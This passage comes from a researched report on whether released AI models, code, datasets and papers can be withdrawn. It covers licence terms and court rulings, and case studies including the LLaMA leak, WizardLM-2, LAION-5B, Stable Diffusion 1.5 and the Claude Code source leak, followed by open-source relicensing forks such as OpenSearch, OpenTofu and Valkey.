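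By December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. Meta had sent takedown notices over copies of its first Llama model, but these relied on copyright. There were plenty of potential test cases, because people were using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its licence forbade. The San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of websites that offered this, using public law instead of the licence. Henderson and Lemley prefer that approach, because a statute can forbid a harmful use even if the user never agreed to any terms.

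California's AI Transparency Act combines the two approaches. It requires certain developers to include a licence term obliging licensees to keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer who discovers that a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on copyright in the weights. But the developer has to know who the licensee is, and someone who downloaded the weights from a mirror may not be a licensee.

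### Other people's works inside a model

A model may also contain works that belong to someone else, who could then ask a court to stop the model's distribution. Courts in London and Munich considered this in November 2025.

The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had trained partly on photographs from Getty Images. Getty dropped its claim about copying during training because, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains, the evidence indicated that the training had taken place on servers outside the United Kingdom. It still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the model qualified as one because making the weights in Britain would have infringed its copyright. It did not argue that the weights stored its photographs. Justice Joanna Smith disagreed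 with Getty, and SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes her finding that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works".

CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the judge nevertheless gave permission to appeal, because no British court had considered the question and the answer could affect other software. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as ongoing on 23 November.

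A Getty victory could matter more for downloads than for online services. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability brings the weights into the United Kingdom only when somebody downloads them. The web version runs on servers abroad, so Stability could presumably keep offering it to British users. The ruling would then restrict the downloadable version, which is the hardest to withdraw.

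The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that memorising the lyrics in the model was itself reproduction and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover it (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" and said it did not need to establish exactly how memorisation works (Taylor Wessing, 2025). It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells.

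The two rulings, which The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents as a direct contradiction, conflict on whether weights can contain a copyright work, but the courts considered different evidence and legal questions. GEMA could show that the model produced lyrics in response to simple prompts, while Getty never claimed that copies were stored. Each conclusion could be right about the model in question, since a model may memorise some works and not others. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the Munich court stretched the idea of reproduction too far and undermined the purpose of the mining exception. The American court in *Kadrey v. Meta* did not examine whether weights are copies.

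The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026 in a case against the music generator company Suno. It ordered Suno to stop storing six songs in the model's parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. The court also applied American copyright law and ordered Suno to stop using the songs for training in the United States. Neither German judgment is final. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the OpenAI case is before the Munich appeal court.

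OpenAI and Suno can both respond by changing what they run. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court accepted that training data is hard to remove from a finished model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing infringement. The article suggests filters or retraining. The developer of an open-weight model could retrain too, but everyone who had downloaded the earlier version would still have it. On the court's reasoning, a German company that kept such a copy on its servers might be storing an unlawful reproduction. GEMA would have to find the company and sue it separately.

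### Licences that reserve a power to withdraw or restrict

Some developers include termination clauses in their licences. Meta's Llama licences let Meta terminate the agreement with a user who breaches it, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. A user who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property also loses the licence. Neither clause gives Meta a general power to revoke the licence of a user who has kept to the terms.

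CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion, reserves the licensor's right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. Users must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. But the licence also describes its copyright grant as perpetual and irrevocable, so the licensor could not stop all use of the model simply by cancelling the permission.

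Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, propose licences that would give developers powers they now lack. A developer who released a model under one of these licences could make everyone move to a newer version, add restrictions on use, or end use altogether. The licences would be named by adding an "M", for "Modifiable", to the names of existing ones, as in M-Apache 2.0.

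| Terms | What the licensor can do | When | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama licences | Terminate one user's licence | The user breaches the terms | Stop using the model and delete it |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Restrict use remotely; issue updates | Restrictions require a violation; updates do not | Make reasonable efforts to use the latest version |
| Modifiable licences (proposed) | Force an update, add restrictions or end all use | The licensor believes in good faith that continued use would cause harm or liability | Comply by a deadline and pass the notice on |

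Gagnon and colleagues give the example of a model that analyses how people move, released to prevent accidents at work. The developer learns that others are using it for mass surveillance and bans that use for everyone, giving users 30 days to comply. If the model turned out to have too many dangerous uses, the developer could revoke the licence completely. The developer could not use these powers to start charging royalties, to exclude a competitor or to retaliate against a particular user. Anyone who had redistributed the model would have to pass the change on to the people they had given it to.

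They compare adopting such a licence to a fork that changes terms, but it would change more than a fork does. After an ordinary fork or relicensing, people with the old version can keep using it, whereas under a Modifiable licence they might have to stop. A company that built a product on the model would depend on the developer continuing to think well of it, and might well choose a model under plain Apache 2.0 instead.

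All three sets of terms are hard to apply to a researcher who downloads a model properly and then runs it on an offline computer. Meta's contract binds the researcher, but Meta would not find out about a breach. OpenRAIL-M's remote restriction would not work on an ordinary weights file, which cannot receive instructions, although developers could try to add technical locks. Under a Modifiable licence, the researcher might never see the notice of new terms posted in the project's repository, and so could break them unknowingly.

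An anonymous user who downloads the file from a mirror is even harder to reach. The user may never have accepted the licence, and the developer doesn't know whom to notify or sue. The duty to pass on changes helps only if the mirror's operator obeys it, and an operator who removed the licence from the download page is unlikely to. Gagnon and colleagues concede that notices in licence files alone would probably not reach all downstream users, but they reject as defeatist the idea that nothing can be done after release.

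A known company abroad that accepted the terms is a more realistic target. The Llama licences specify California law and courts, but if the company had no American assets and ignored an order to delete the model, Meta would need help from a local court. Courts in many countries enforce foreign judgments for money more readily than foreign orders to do something. A company that sells in the United States has a strong reason to comply voluntarily, so these clauses are most useful against businesses that would lose a lot by ignoring them.

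### Methods in published papers

A published method is even harder to withdraw than a weights file, because copyright does not cover the procedure that a paper describes. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the US Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book explaining a bookkeeping system did not stop other people from using the system. Likewise, a programmer can read an AI paper and write new code for its method without copying the authors' code.

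Trade secret law can protect a method as long as it stays secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing the method ends that protection, but a laboratory that publishes only part of it can still keep the rest secret. This is one advantage of describing training data vaguely, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Releasing a model's weights ends any secrecy in the weights themselves, but not in an undisclosed training recipe. Trade secret law does allow others to work out the recipe from the released model if they can.

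If someone leaks a trade secret, its owner can sue the leaker but may soon lose any claim against the public. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned a preliminary injunction against a man who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs, because the program had already spread so widely online that the information in it was probably no longer secret.

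A patent is the one ordinary private right that can restrict the use of a published method. It normally lasts 20 years from filing and applies even to someone who invents the same thing independently. In return, the applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes that description, so a patent also helps the knowledge spread. A laboratory that regrets a paper several years later cannot patent the method to suppress it, because in the United States an inventor must file within one year of publishing, and in Europe publication normally rules out a later patent.

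Google did apply in time to patent the Transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. It filed its first provisional application on 23 May 2017, about three weeks before its researchers released *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the design. Google received US patent 10,452,978 in October 2019, and it should expire in 2038. The patent's first claim covers a network with an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. Many chatbots use only a decoder, so they might fall outside that claim, but Google later obtained another patent, on decoder-only networks.

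Google is not publicly known to have asserted the Transformer patent in any lawsuit, although a private demand for a licence might not become public. Google has never explained in detail why it has not publicly pursued competitors. One possible reason is that they also own AI patents and could countersue. A defendant would also argue that the claims cover an abstract mathematical idea, which US law does not allow anyone to patent.

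Google released Tensor2Tensor, a library containing its own implementation of the Transformer, under Apache 2.0, which gives users of that code a patent licence. Someone who writes a separate implementation from the paper does not automatically receive the same licence, so Google could in theory sue them for patent infringement.

Such a lawsuit would have limited reach. An American patent covers making, using and selling the invention in the United States, so it would not stop a laboratory in China from training and using Transformers there. Running a model privately can infringe a patent, but Google would struggle to detect it. Google could sue cloud companies and large American developers, and a court might award damages or, less predictably, order them to stop.

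## Attempts to withdraw AI models, code and data

Publishers who regret a release usually delete their own page and, if copies have appeared elsewhere, write to the websites that host them. They rarely sue. In the United States these letters usually rely on section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The sender identifies the work and the location of the copies, and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use. A host that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection from liability for what its users upload, so hosts usually comply quickly, without a judge first examining the claim.

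Most AI code is on GitHub, where forks complicate takedowns. GitHub links every repository to its forks, and disabling the parent used to disable them all automatically. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* announced that copyright owners would have to investigate and list each fork, because forks can differ a lot from the original. However, if a network has more than a hundred repositories and the owner alleges that all or most of the forks infringe, GitHub disables the whole network. A single notice can therefore remove hundreds or thousands of copies, some of which may be lawful.

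### Meta's LLaMA weights

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. Meta approved applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop. A week later someone posted a link to the complete package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to switch off. Somebody also proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page.

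*Runaway LLaMA* reports that users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face as well, and that Meta filed takedown requests. GitHub's public record includes one dated 20 March, 17 days after the link appeared. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) named a single repository but alleged that most of its forks also infringed, so GitHub disabled the entire network of 403 repositories. Meta claimed to own the copyright "and/or" exclusive rights in LLaMA. It is doubtful that model weights can be copyrighted, but GitHub could act on the notice without resolving that question.

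The notice had no effect on the torrent. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the full model had appeared online within days, "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Meta released Llama 2 for general download the following month, which removed most of the reason to pursue copies of the first model. The original weights still circulate, as does llama.cpp, which a developer began in March 2023 to run LLaMA on a laptop.

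### Microsoft's WizardLM-2

Unlike the LLaMA weights, which were leaked against Meta's wishes, WizardLM-2 was published deliberately. Microsoft researchers released its two language models under Apache 2.0 on 15 April 2024. The larger was a further-trained version of a model from the French company Mistral. The researchers deleted both models a few hours later because they had skipped the toxicity testing that Microsoft required before a release.

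By then several people had downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The Apache licence allowed this, so Microsoft had no obvious grounds for a takedown notice. The cloud company OctoAI had also just started offering the larger model to customers. It kept the model available with an "experimental" label and published its own tests as *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. The deletion therefore left people using a model without Microsoft's test results, which was roughly what Microsoft had wanted to avoid.

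Microsoft had more success withholding what it had not yet released. The researchers had promised a third model, with 70 billion parameters, which seems never to have been released. They also made their earlier models and datasets private. People had been downloading those models more than 100,000 times a month, and some public demonstrations that depended on them stopped working. Rehosted copies of the two deleted models stayed online long afterwards.

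A similar case may have occurred in July 2026. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reports that Microsoft took down three versions of a four-billion-parameter image generator and that users responded by sharing mirrors. This is weak evidence because 0dev is an anonymous summary site and Microsoft has not confirmed the account.

### The LAION-5B dataset

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B in March 2022. It was a list of about 5.85 billion links to images, each with a caption, and developers used it to train image generators. The list did not contain the images, so anyone training on them had to download them from the original websites.

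In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries in the LAION-5B dataset suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material. LAION took the dataset offline that month. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. It had removed 2,236 links after checking the dataset against lists from child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain.

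LAION withdrew the old list after copies had been spreading for 21 months. It urged laboratories that still had a copy to switch to the new version, but could not force them to, and the old list's Creative Commons licence was irrevocable. The risk of prosecution probably led more people to stop using the old list than LAION's request did, because possessing child sexual abuse images is illegal in most countries and a laboratory that had downloaded the whole dataset might have them on its disks.

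LAION-5B is also the one case here in which something close to a recall was possible. When a website deletes an image, the link stops working in every copy of the list, including copies that nobody knows about. Deletion doesn't affect images already downloaded or models already trained on them.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The AI company Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022, with funding from Stability AI, and Stability promptly asked for its removal. Both companies had a plausible claim to the model, so Hugging Face could not easily act on the request. In the discussion thread *Legal issue(s)*, its staff replied that they did not know what agreements existed between the two companies. They marked the model as having disputed ownership, left it online and asked both companies to explain themselves in public. Stability soon dropped the request.

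The model disappeared nearly two years later. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes it as particularly implicated in producing child sexual abuse material and raises the concern that its developers may have trained it on real images of abuse. While preparing the article, its writers asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model, then found that the page had gone. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and suggested asking Runway, which did not reply. Runway had deleted its repository without giving a reason, so a link to the writers' question is plausible but unproven.

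Volunteers were maintaining a copy on Hugging Face by the first week of September. The model's licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, permits redistribution, so Runway could not easily object. In November 2025, more than a year after the deletion, Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads for this copy. The site's counter normally covers the previous month and includes automated requests, so the number of people was certainly much smaller. That is still not far below the three million downloads a month for OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss-120b.

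Runway's deletion also left every modified version of the model in place, and people could still use those versions without Runway's page. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Copies appear even more reliably when a host gives warning. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. It gave uploaders a short period before removal, and other users organised an archive in that time. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. The delay was fair to uploaders, who might have had no other copy of their work, but it made the ban much less effective.

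### The source code of Claude Code

Claude Code is a program that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and edit software on a user's computer. Anthropic sells it as a closed product. Companies normally distribute such programs as compressed code, which computers can run but people struggle to read. On 30 March 2026, Anthropic uploaded version 2.1.88 to npm, a public registry of software packages, and accidentally included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. *Inside Claude Code* explains that Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, used this file to recover and publish about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files.

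The announcement on X drew more than 30 million views, according to Bloomberg's *Claude Code leak* (2026). The leak exposed the software around the model, which controls what information the model receives and which tools it may use. It did not include any model weights, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026). A competitor could learn from the leaked code, but running Claude itself still required access to Anthropic's servers.

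Anthropic removed the package promptly. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks by that point, though other counts are lower. Anthropic then sent GitHub a takedown request, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. Many were lawful forks of Anthropic's separate, public Claude Code repository. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks within hours, and that GitHub restored the others.

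The headline figure is the number of repositories affected, not the number of notices sent. Jenkins cites GitHub's totals for 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice. Anthropic's original request led GitHub to disable about a sixth as many repositories as all the notices in 2025. Anthropic's corrected request excluded nearly 99 per cent of the repositories disabled under the original.

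While Anthropic was dealing with the copies, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of the program in Python. The result, Claw-Code, gained 100,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in a day. Freire (2026) reports in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* that Jin published it before GitHub could process the takedown requests. The requests covered only direct copies, in the original programming language. Claw-Code was still on GitHub at the end of April.

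Anthropic might have a claim against Claw-Code, because translating a program into another language can infringe copyright if the translation copies protected expression from the original. Programmers traditionally avoid this by using a clean room, in which one team studies the program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. An AI tool with access to the original code does both jobs. Freire thinks Anthropic could argue that Claw-Code copies its architecture and structure even if no line is the same. Jenkins points out that nobody has compared the two programs in court.

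Anthropic would have difficulty claiming copyright in Claude Code, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90 per cent of it and American copyright covers only human authorship. Freire argues that Anthropic could still own the choices its engineers made in selecting and arranging the code. On that view, the company had a reasonable basis for removing wholesale copies but would find it harder to stop a rewrite that kept the functions and changed the rest.

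*Vibe Coding*, an August 2026 review of AI-assisted programming, concluded that exposure of a program's code is effectively irreversible once someone can rewrite the program overnight into a form that takedowns do not cover. This is about right for the design of Claude Code as of March, but the leak captured only one version, and Anthropic has continued to develop the product. Freire found that the original leaked files were also still available in April, on decentralised sites that are harder to reach with a DMCA notice.

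### Withdrawn papers on arXiv

Withdrawing a paper from arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their work before peer review, leaves its earlier versions available to readers. The withdrawal adds a new version with no text. Its page keeps the title and abstract and shows a withdrawal notice, usually with a reason. Authors give arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute a paper when they submit it, so they cannot later demand its deletion. arXiv does remove the text in rare cases, for example if the submitter had no right to grant that licence.

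*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* was withdrawn in June 2023 with a note that its authors lacked permission to release the data. They had collected 4,550 questions from courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and reported that GPT-4, with suitable prompting, answered a test set perfectly. Earlier that month, three MIT students examined the published data and found that some questions could not be answered from the information given, and that the procedure let GPT-4 keep trying until a grader with access to the answers accepted its response. The paper's first version, which claims the perfect score, remains available.

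This suits a server meant to keep a record of research, since anyone who cited the paper may need to check its claims, but it doesn't suit an author who has come to think that a method is dangerous. An employer also can't do much about a paper that its author won't withdraw. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in a former doctoral student's paper on AI and scientific discovery. MIT had told him to request withdrawal, and when he did not, it had to write to arXiv to ask it to mark the paper as withdrawn.

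### The cases compared

The table sets each case against the four senses of taking something back.

| Case | Distribution from the source | Legal permission | Copies held by others | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Meta had never offered it to the public; hosts removed some copies | The public had none to lose | Still circulating by torrent | The paper stayed public |
| WizardLM-2 | Stopped within hours | Apache 2.0 continued | Rehosted almost at once | Unaffected |
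| LAION-5B | Stopped, then replaced after eight months | Creative Commons licence continued | LAION asked holders to switch; dead links fail in every copy | Trained models remained |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stopped after nearly two years | OpenRAIL-M continued | Volunteers' copy online within days | Modified versions remained |
| Claude Code | Stopped promptly | The public had none to lose | GitHub disabled 97 repositories; other sites kept copies | A rewrite appeared overnight |
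| MIT curriculum paper | Latest version only | arXiv's licence continued | Earlier version stayed on arXiv itself | Unaffected |

None of these withdrawals involved revoking a licence. Meta and Anthropic had not granted the public a licence, and Microsoft, Runway and LAION did not try to cancel theirs. The long-running dispute over whether a licensor can revoke a permissive licence therefore did not affect the outcome in any of these cases.

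### Effects on users and companies

The most immediate effect was that software stopped working. Programs often fetch a model by the name of its publisher and repository, so deleting the repository can break programs that contain that name. On 30 August 2024, dn6, a maintainer of Hugging Face's image-generation library Diffusers, warned that one common way of loading Stable Diffusion files now failed because it looked up settings in Runway's deleted repository. People who had the repository saved on their own machines were unaffected. Everyone else had to change a line of code to point the program to another copy.

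Runway's deletion of the model's repository stopped some people. Almost a year later, in *License Agreement Error*, aki0327 asked for help on Hugging Face's forum because the model's page showed an error and there was no licence agreement to accept. The user thought the problem was with their own account. Another member explained the deletion and suggested a copy. A withdrawal like this stops people who don't know that copies exist and don't ask. It probably deters someone acting on impulse, but it would hardly slow down anyone with a plan.

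Withdrawal also ended official maintenance. The volunteers' copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has not changed since September 2024, and Hugging Face lists it under "legacy deprecated" models. This matters less for weights than for software, since the weights still produce the same images as before. A copy of Claude Code from March 2026 loses value faster, because Anthropic keeps adding features and fixing security flaws in the official version.

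Companies and universities were more careful than anonymous users. After the LLaMA leak, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, cautioned people against uploading the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The academic team behind Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, so users had to obtain the original weights themselves. Other groups spent heavily to avoid Meta's licence altogether. The AI company Together led RedPajama, a project that rebuilt LLaMA's training data from the description in the paper, and researchers at Berkeley trained an openly licensed substitute on that data. Meta's restrictions kept cautious organisations away from the leaked file, but they could still use the published method to get something similar.

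A legal notice can still lead the project it names to remove models years later. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* reports, without confirmation from Meta, that a free-software project removed its Llama derivatives in May 2026 after receiving one.

Companies' caution depended largely on the licence. OctoAI openly sold access to WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it, because Apache 2.0 permitted this. No established company seems to have openly sold access to the leaked LLaMA weights. A publisher that has never granted a permissive licence can therefore keep a withdrawn model out of much of the commercial market, even if anyone can find the file.

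### Withdrawals that nobody noticed

These cases are a poor guide to how often withdrawal fails. Journalists and researchers wrote about them because copies survived, and successful withdrawals give them little to write about. The works were also famous, or became famous when someone tried to remove them, and people are quick to save copies of works they have just heard about.

In February 2025, Anthropic exposed the code of an earlier version of Claude Code in a similar way, then removed the software and took the public code down, according to Nolan. That leak attracted far less attention. Some copies may still have spread, since a notice from Anthropic (2025) the following month led GitHub to disable a network of 438 repositories, possibly for that code. But nobody seems to have built a famous rewrite from it.

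The 47,288 GitHub repositories affected in 2025 would make a better sample. A researcher could choose a few hundred at random on the day of removal, search for the same files elsewhere after a week, a month and a year, and record how popular each repository had been. The results would miss private copies and files passed between friends, but they would show whether an obscure repository normally disappears when its host removes it. That seems likely for code that only a handful of people downloaded.

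The bias matters less for the models that governments and laboratories would most want to withdraw. A new open-weight model that is close to the most capable general models attracts thousands of downloads on its first day, so it would resemble LLaMA and WizardLM-2 much more than an abandoned student project. Microsoft acted within hours, controlled the official pages and faced no opposition from the host, but was still too late to withdraw WizardLM-2.

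## Licence changes and forks in software infrastructure

Microsoft, Runway and LAION withdrew their work by deleting it, but companies that come to regret the open-source licence on their popular software usually leave the old versions online and release the next one on stricter terms. Users then have to accept the new terms, stay on the last open version or move to a fork. Owners of several widely used databases and cloud tools have changed licences this way since 2018, and so has Hugging Face with a server for AI models.

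### How an owner changes the terms

Suppose a company releases seven versions of a database under Apache 2.0, then releases version 8 under a licence that forbids anyone to sell the database as a hosted service. Most of the code in version 8 is old, and anyone can still take that code from a copy of version 7 under Apache 2.0. Mitchell explains that the new terms matter only for what changed between the two versions. He also points out that no common open licence contains a promise to keep working on a project, let alone to do so on particular terms.

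A company's power to change a project's licence depends on the old licence and on who holds the copyright. If the old licence is permissive, the company, like anyone else, can include other people's contributions in a version with a stricter licence, but if it is copyleft, the company needs the rights to every contribution. Many companies collect these rights in advance through a contributor licence agreement, which outside developers must accept before the company takes their code. Other projects ask only for a Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors confirm that they may submit the code under the project's existing licence. This gives the project's owner no extra rights, so changing a copyleft licence later is much harder.

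An owner can also announce new terms for versions already released, but users can still choose the old terms. Mitchell gives the example of the many projects under version 2 of the GPL that added version 3 when it appeared, so users could comply with either. To remove the old terms, the owner would have to revoke the licence, which none of the companies below attempted.

### Three projects and their forks

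Companies that relicense usually blame cloud providers, who sell the software as a service and, in the companies' view, contribute too little to it. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) describes how investors press a company for better returns, the company adopts a more restrictive licence, and users or contributors respond with a fork. Foster directs data science at CHAOSS, a project that studies the health of open-source communities. She examined who wrote the code before and after three such changes, and extended the data in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026).

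The table counts people who made at least ten commits (recorded changes to the code) in a year for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the other projects.

| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Searches large collections of text and logs | Sets up cloud servers from written instructions | Stores data in memory for fast access |
| Open licence | Apache 2.0 | Mozilla Public License 2.0 | BSD, three-clause |
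| Date of change | 3 February 2021 | 10 August 2023 | 20 March 2024 |
| Outside contributors in the year before | 3, with 1% of commits | 2, with 1% of commits | 12, with 54% of commits |
| Fork | OpenSearch, 12 April 2021 | OpenTofu, 5 September 2023 | Valkey, 28 March 2024 |
| Contributors to the fork in its first year | 9, of whom 7 worked for Amazon | 31 at 11 organisations | 52 at 13 companies |
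| Open licence added later | AGPL, 29 August 2024 | None listed by March 2026 | AGPL, 1 May 2025 |

The owners of Elasticsearch and Redis each adopted the Server Side Public License alongside a licence of their own. The Server Side Public License requires a company that sells the software as a service to publish the code for the whole service, including its management and backup tools. HashiCorp moved Terraform to the Business Source License to stop competitors from building commercial products on it. Versions released under that licence become open source after a set period of at most four years.

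Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, lost almost no contributors after the licence change because it had hardly any outside its own staff. Its employees wrote about 95 per cent of the new code before and after the change. Amazon had been selling Elasticsearch as a service, so it forked version 7.10.2, the last version under Apache 2.0, to create OpenSearch. Nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in its final open year later worked on the fork, and five of them were already at Amazon. Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80 per cent of the lines added to OpenSearch in its first year and still wrote 63 per cent in its last year under Amazon's ownership.

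More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals backed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse its change to Terraform's licence. None of the 31 people who later did most of the work on OpenTofu, the resulting fork, had contributed to Terraform. Spacelift, a company whose product works with Terraform, contributed over half of the added lines. Foster takes OpenTofu as evidence that a fork can succeed without the original developers, though she studied only its first year.

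Redis was different because outsiders did so much of the work. In its last year under an open licence, twelve contributors from other companies made almost twice as many commits as the six regular contributors on Redis's own staff. All twelve stopped contributing regularly to Redis within six months of the licence change. Most moved to Valkey. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, had launched Valkey eight days after Redis announced the change. Redis employees added more lines of code than outsiders before the split, but a few very large changes inflated their total.

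Two of the owners, Elastic and Redis, later partly reversed their licence changes by adding the AGPL as an option. The AGPL is a copyleft licence that requires anyone who runs a modified version for users over a network to offer them the source code. It qualifies as open source but is stricter than the Apache and BSD licences that these projects started with. The forks continued, and Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation 18 days after Elastic announced the AGPL option.

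Foster cites an analysis by Stephens of the research firm RedMonk, who found no evidence that relicensing improved the companies' financial results. In her 2026 update, Foster reports that both the original projects and their forks remain in use, and that some users have switched, especially to OpenTofu and Valkey. She infers this from the numbers of stars and copies on GitHub, which are a rough guide to usage at best.

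Foster chose these three cases because they had forks, so they also make forking look easier than it is. She counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to non-open licences since 2018. Only five had sustained forks: these three, plus Kibana and Vault, which Elastic and HashiCorp relicensed in the same rounds. MongoDB's 2018 licence change started the recent wave but produced no fork. The old licences all allowed forks, but usually nobody provided the money and staff to sustain one.

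### Hugging Face's inference server

The closest case in AI infrastructure is Text Generation Inference (TGI), a Hugging Face program that, like vLLM, serves language models to many users. Hugging Face built it for its own services and released it under Apache 2.0. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM began using it in their products.

In July 2023 Hugging Face moved version 1.0 of Text Generation Inference (TGI) to a licence it had written. Anyone could still read, change and use the code, including inside a business, but selling a hosted service built on it now required a separate agreement. The announcement, *Text-Generation-Inference v1.0+ new license* (OlivierDehaene), acknowledged that this was "not a true open source license" and said that version 0.9.4 and earlier versions stayed under Apache 2.0. It distinguished TGI, which Hugging Face regarded as a commercial product, from community projects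 such as Transformers.

Two forks soon appeared. DeepInfra, a company that sells access to models, couldn't use the new version in its business without an agreement, so Borisov (2023), in *Fork of Text Generation Inference*, announced that the company would maintain the Apache version. A group at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute made the other fork because its members wanted to work faster on their own research and didn't want their contributions to end up behind a restrictive licence.

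Hugging Face abandoned the new licence after about nine months and returned TGI to Apache 2.0. Its release notes for version 2.0, *TGI is back to Apache 2.0!*, listed the change as the first highlight. Julien Chaumond, one of Hugging Face's founders, wrote that the new licence had brought in no additional business and had made community contributions harder, because people are unsure of their legal position as soon as a project leaves the standard licences (quoted in Willison, 2024). This is the company's own account, but it had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

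The return to Apache 2.0 did not keep the project going. Hugging Face stopped adding features, and its *Text Generation Inference* documentation now recommends vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. Hugging Face announced this in December 2025 and made the repository read-only on 21 March 2026, according to *Migrate from Hugging Face TGI to vLLM or SGLang on GPU Cloud* (2026) by Spheron, a company that rents out graphics processors. Anyone may fork the final version and sell it as a service, but they have little reason to when they could use vLLM.

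### New owners and their promises

In 2018 Redis promised in a blog post that its core project would always stay under the BSD licence, but it dropped that licence six years later. AI companies have recently made similar promises about open-source software they are buying. People who rely on that software need to know what they could still use if the company changed its mind.

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, and Anthropic ships Claude Code as a Bun executable. Bun had 7.2 million monthly downloads but no revenue, and its founder described the sale as a way to avoid finding a business model. He promised that the same team would keep developing Bun in public under the MIT licence, and Anthropic also promised to keep that licence.

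On 19 March 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to buy Astral, which makes the Python programming tools uv, Ruff and ty. Python is the main language of AI research. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "plans to support Astral's open source products" after the deal closes, but did not commit to a licence. Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, went slightly further and promised to keep building in the open. On 28 July Astral (2026) released version 0.12.0 of uv on its public GitHub page. OpenAI has kept buying such companies, and on 4 November it announced a deal for Pierre, which makes open-source tools for reviewing code.

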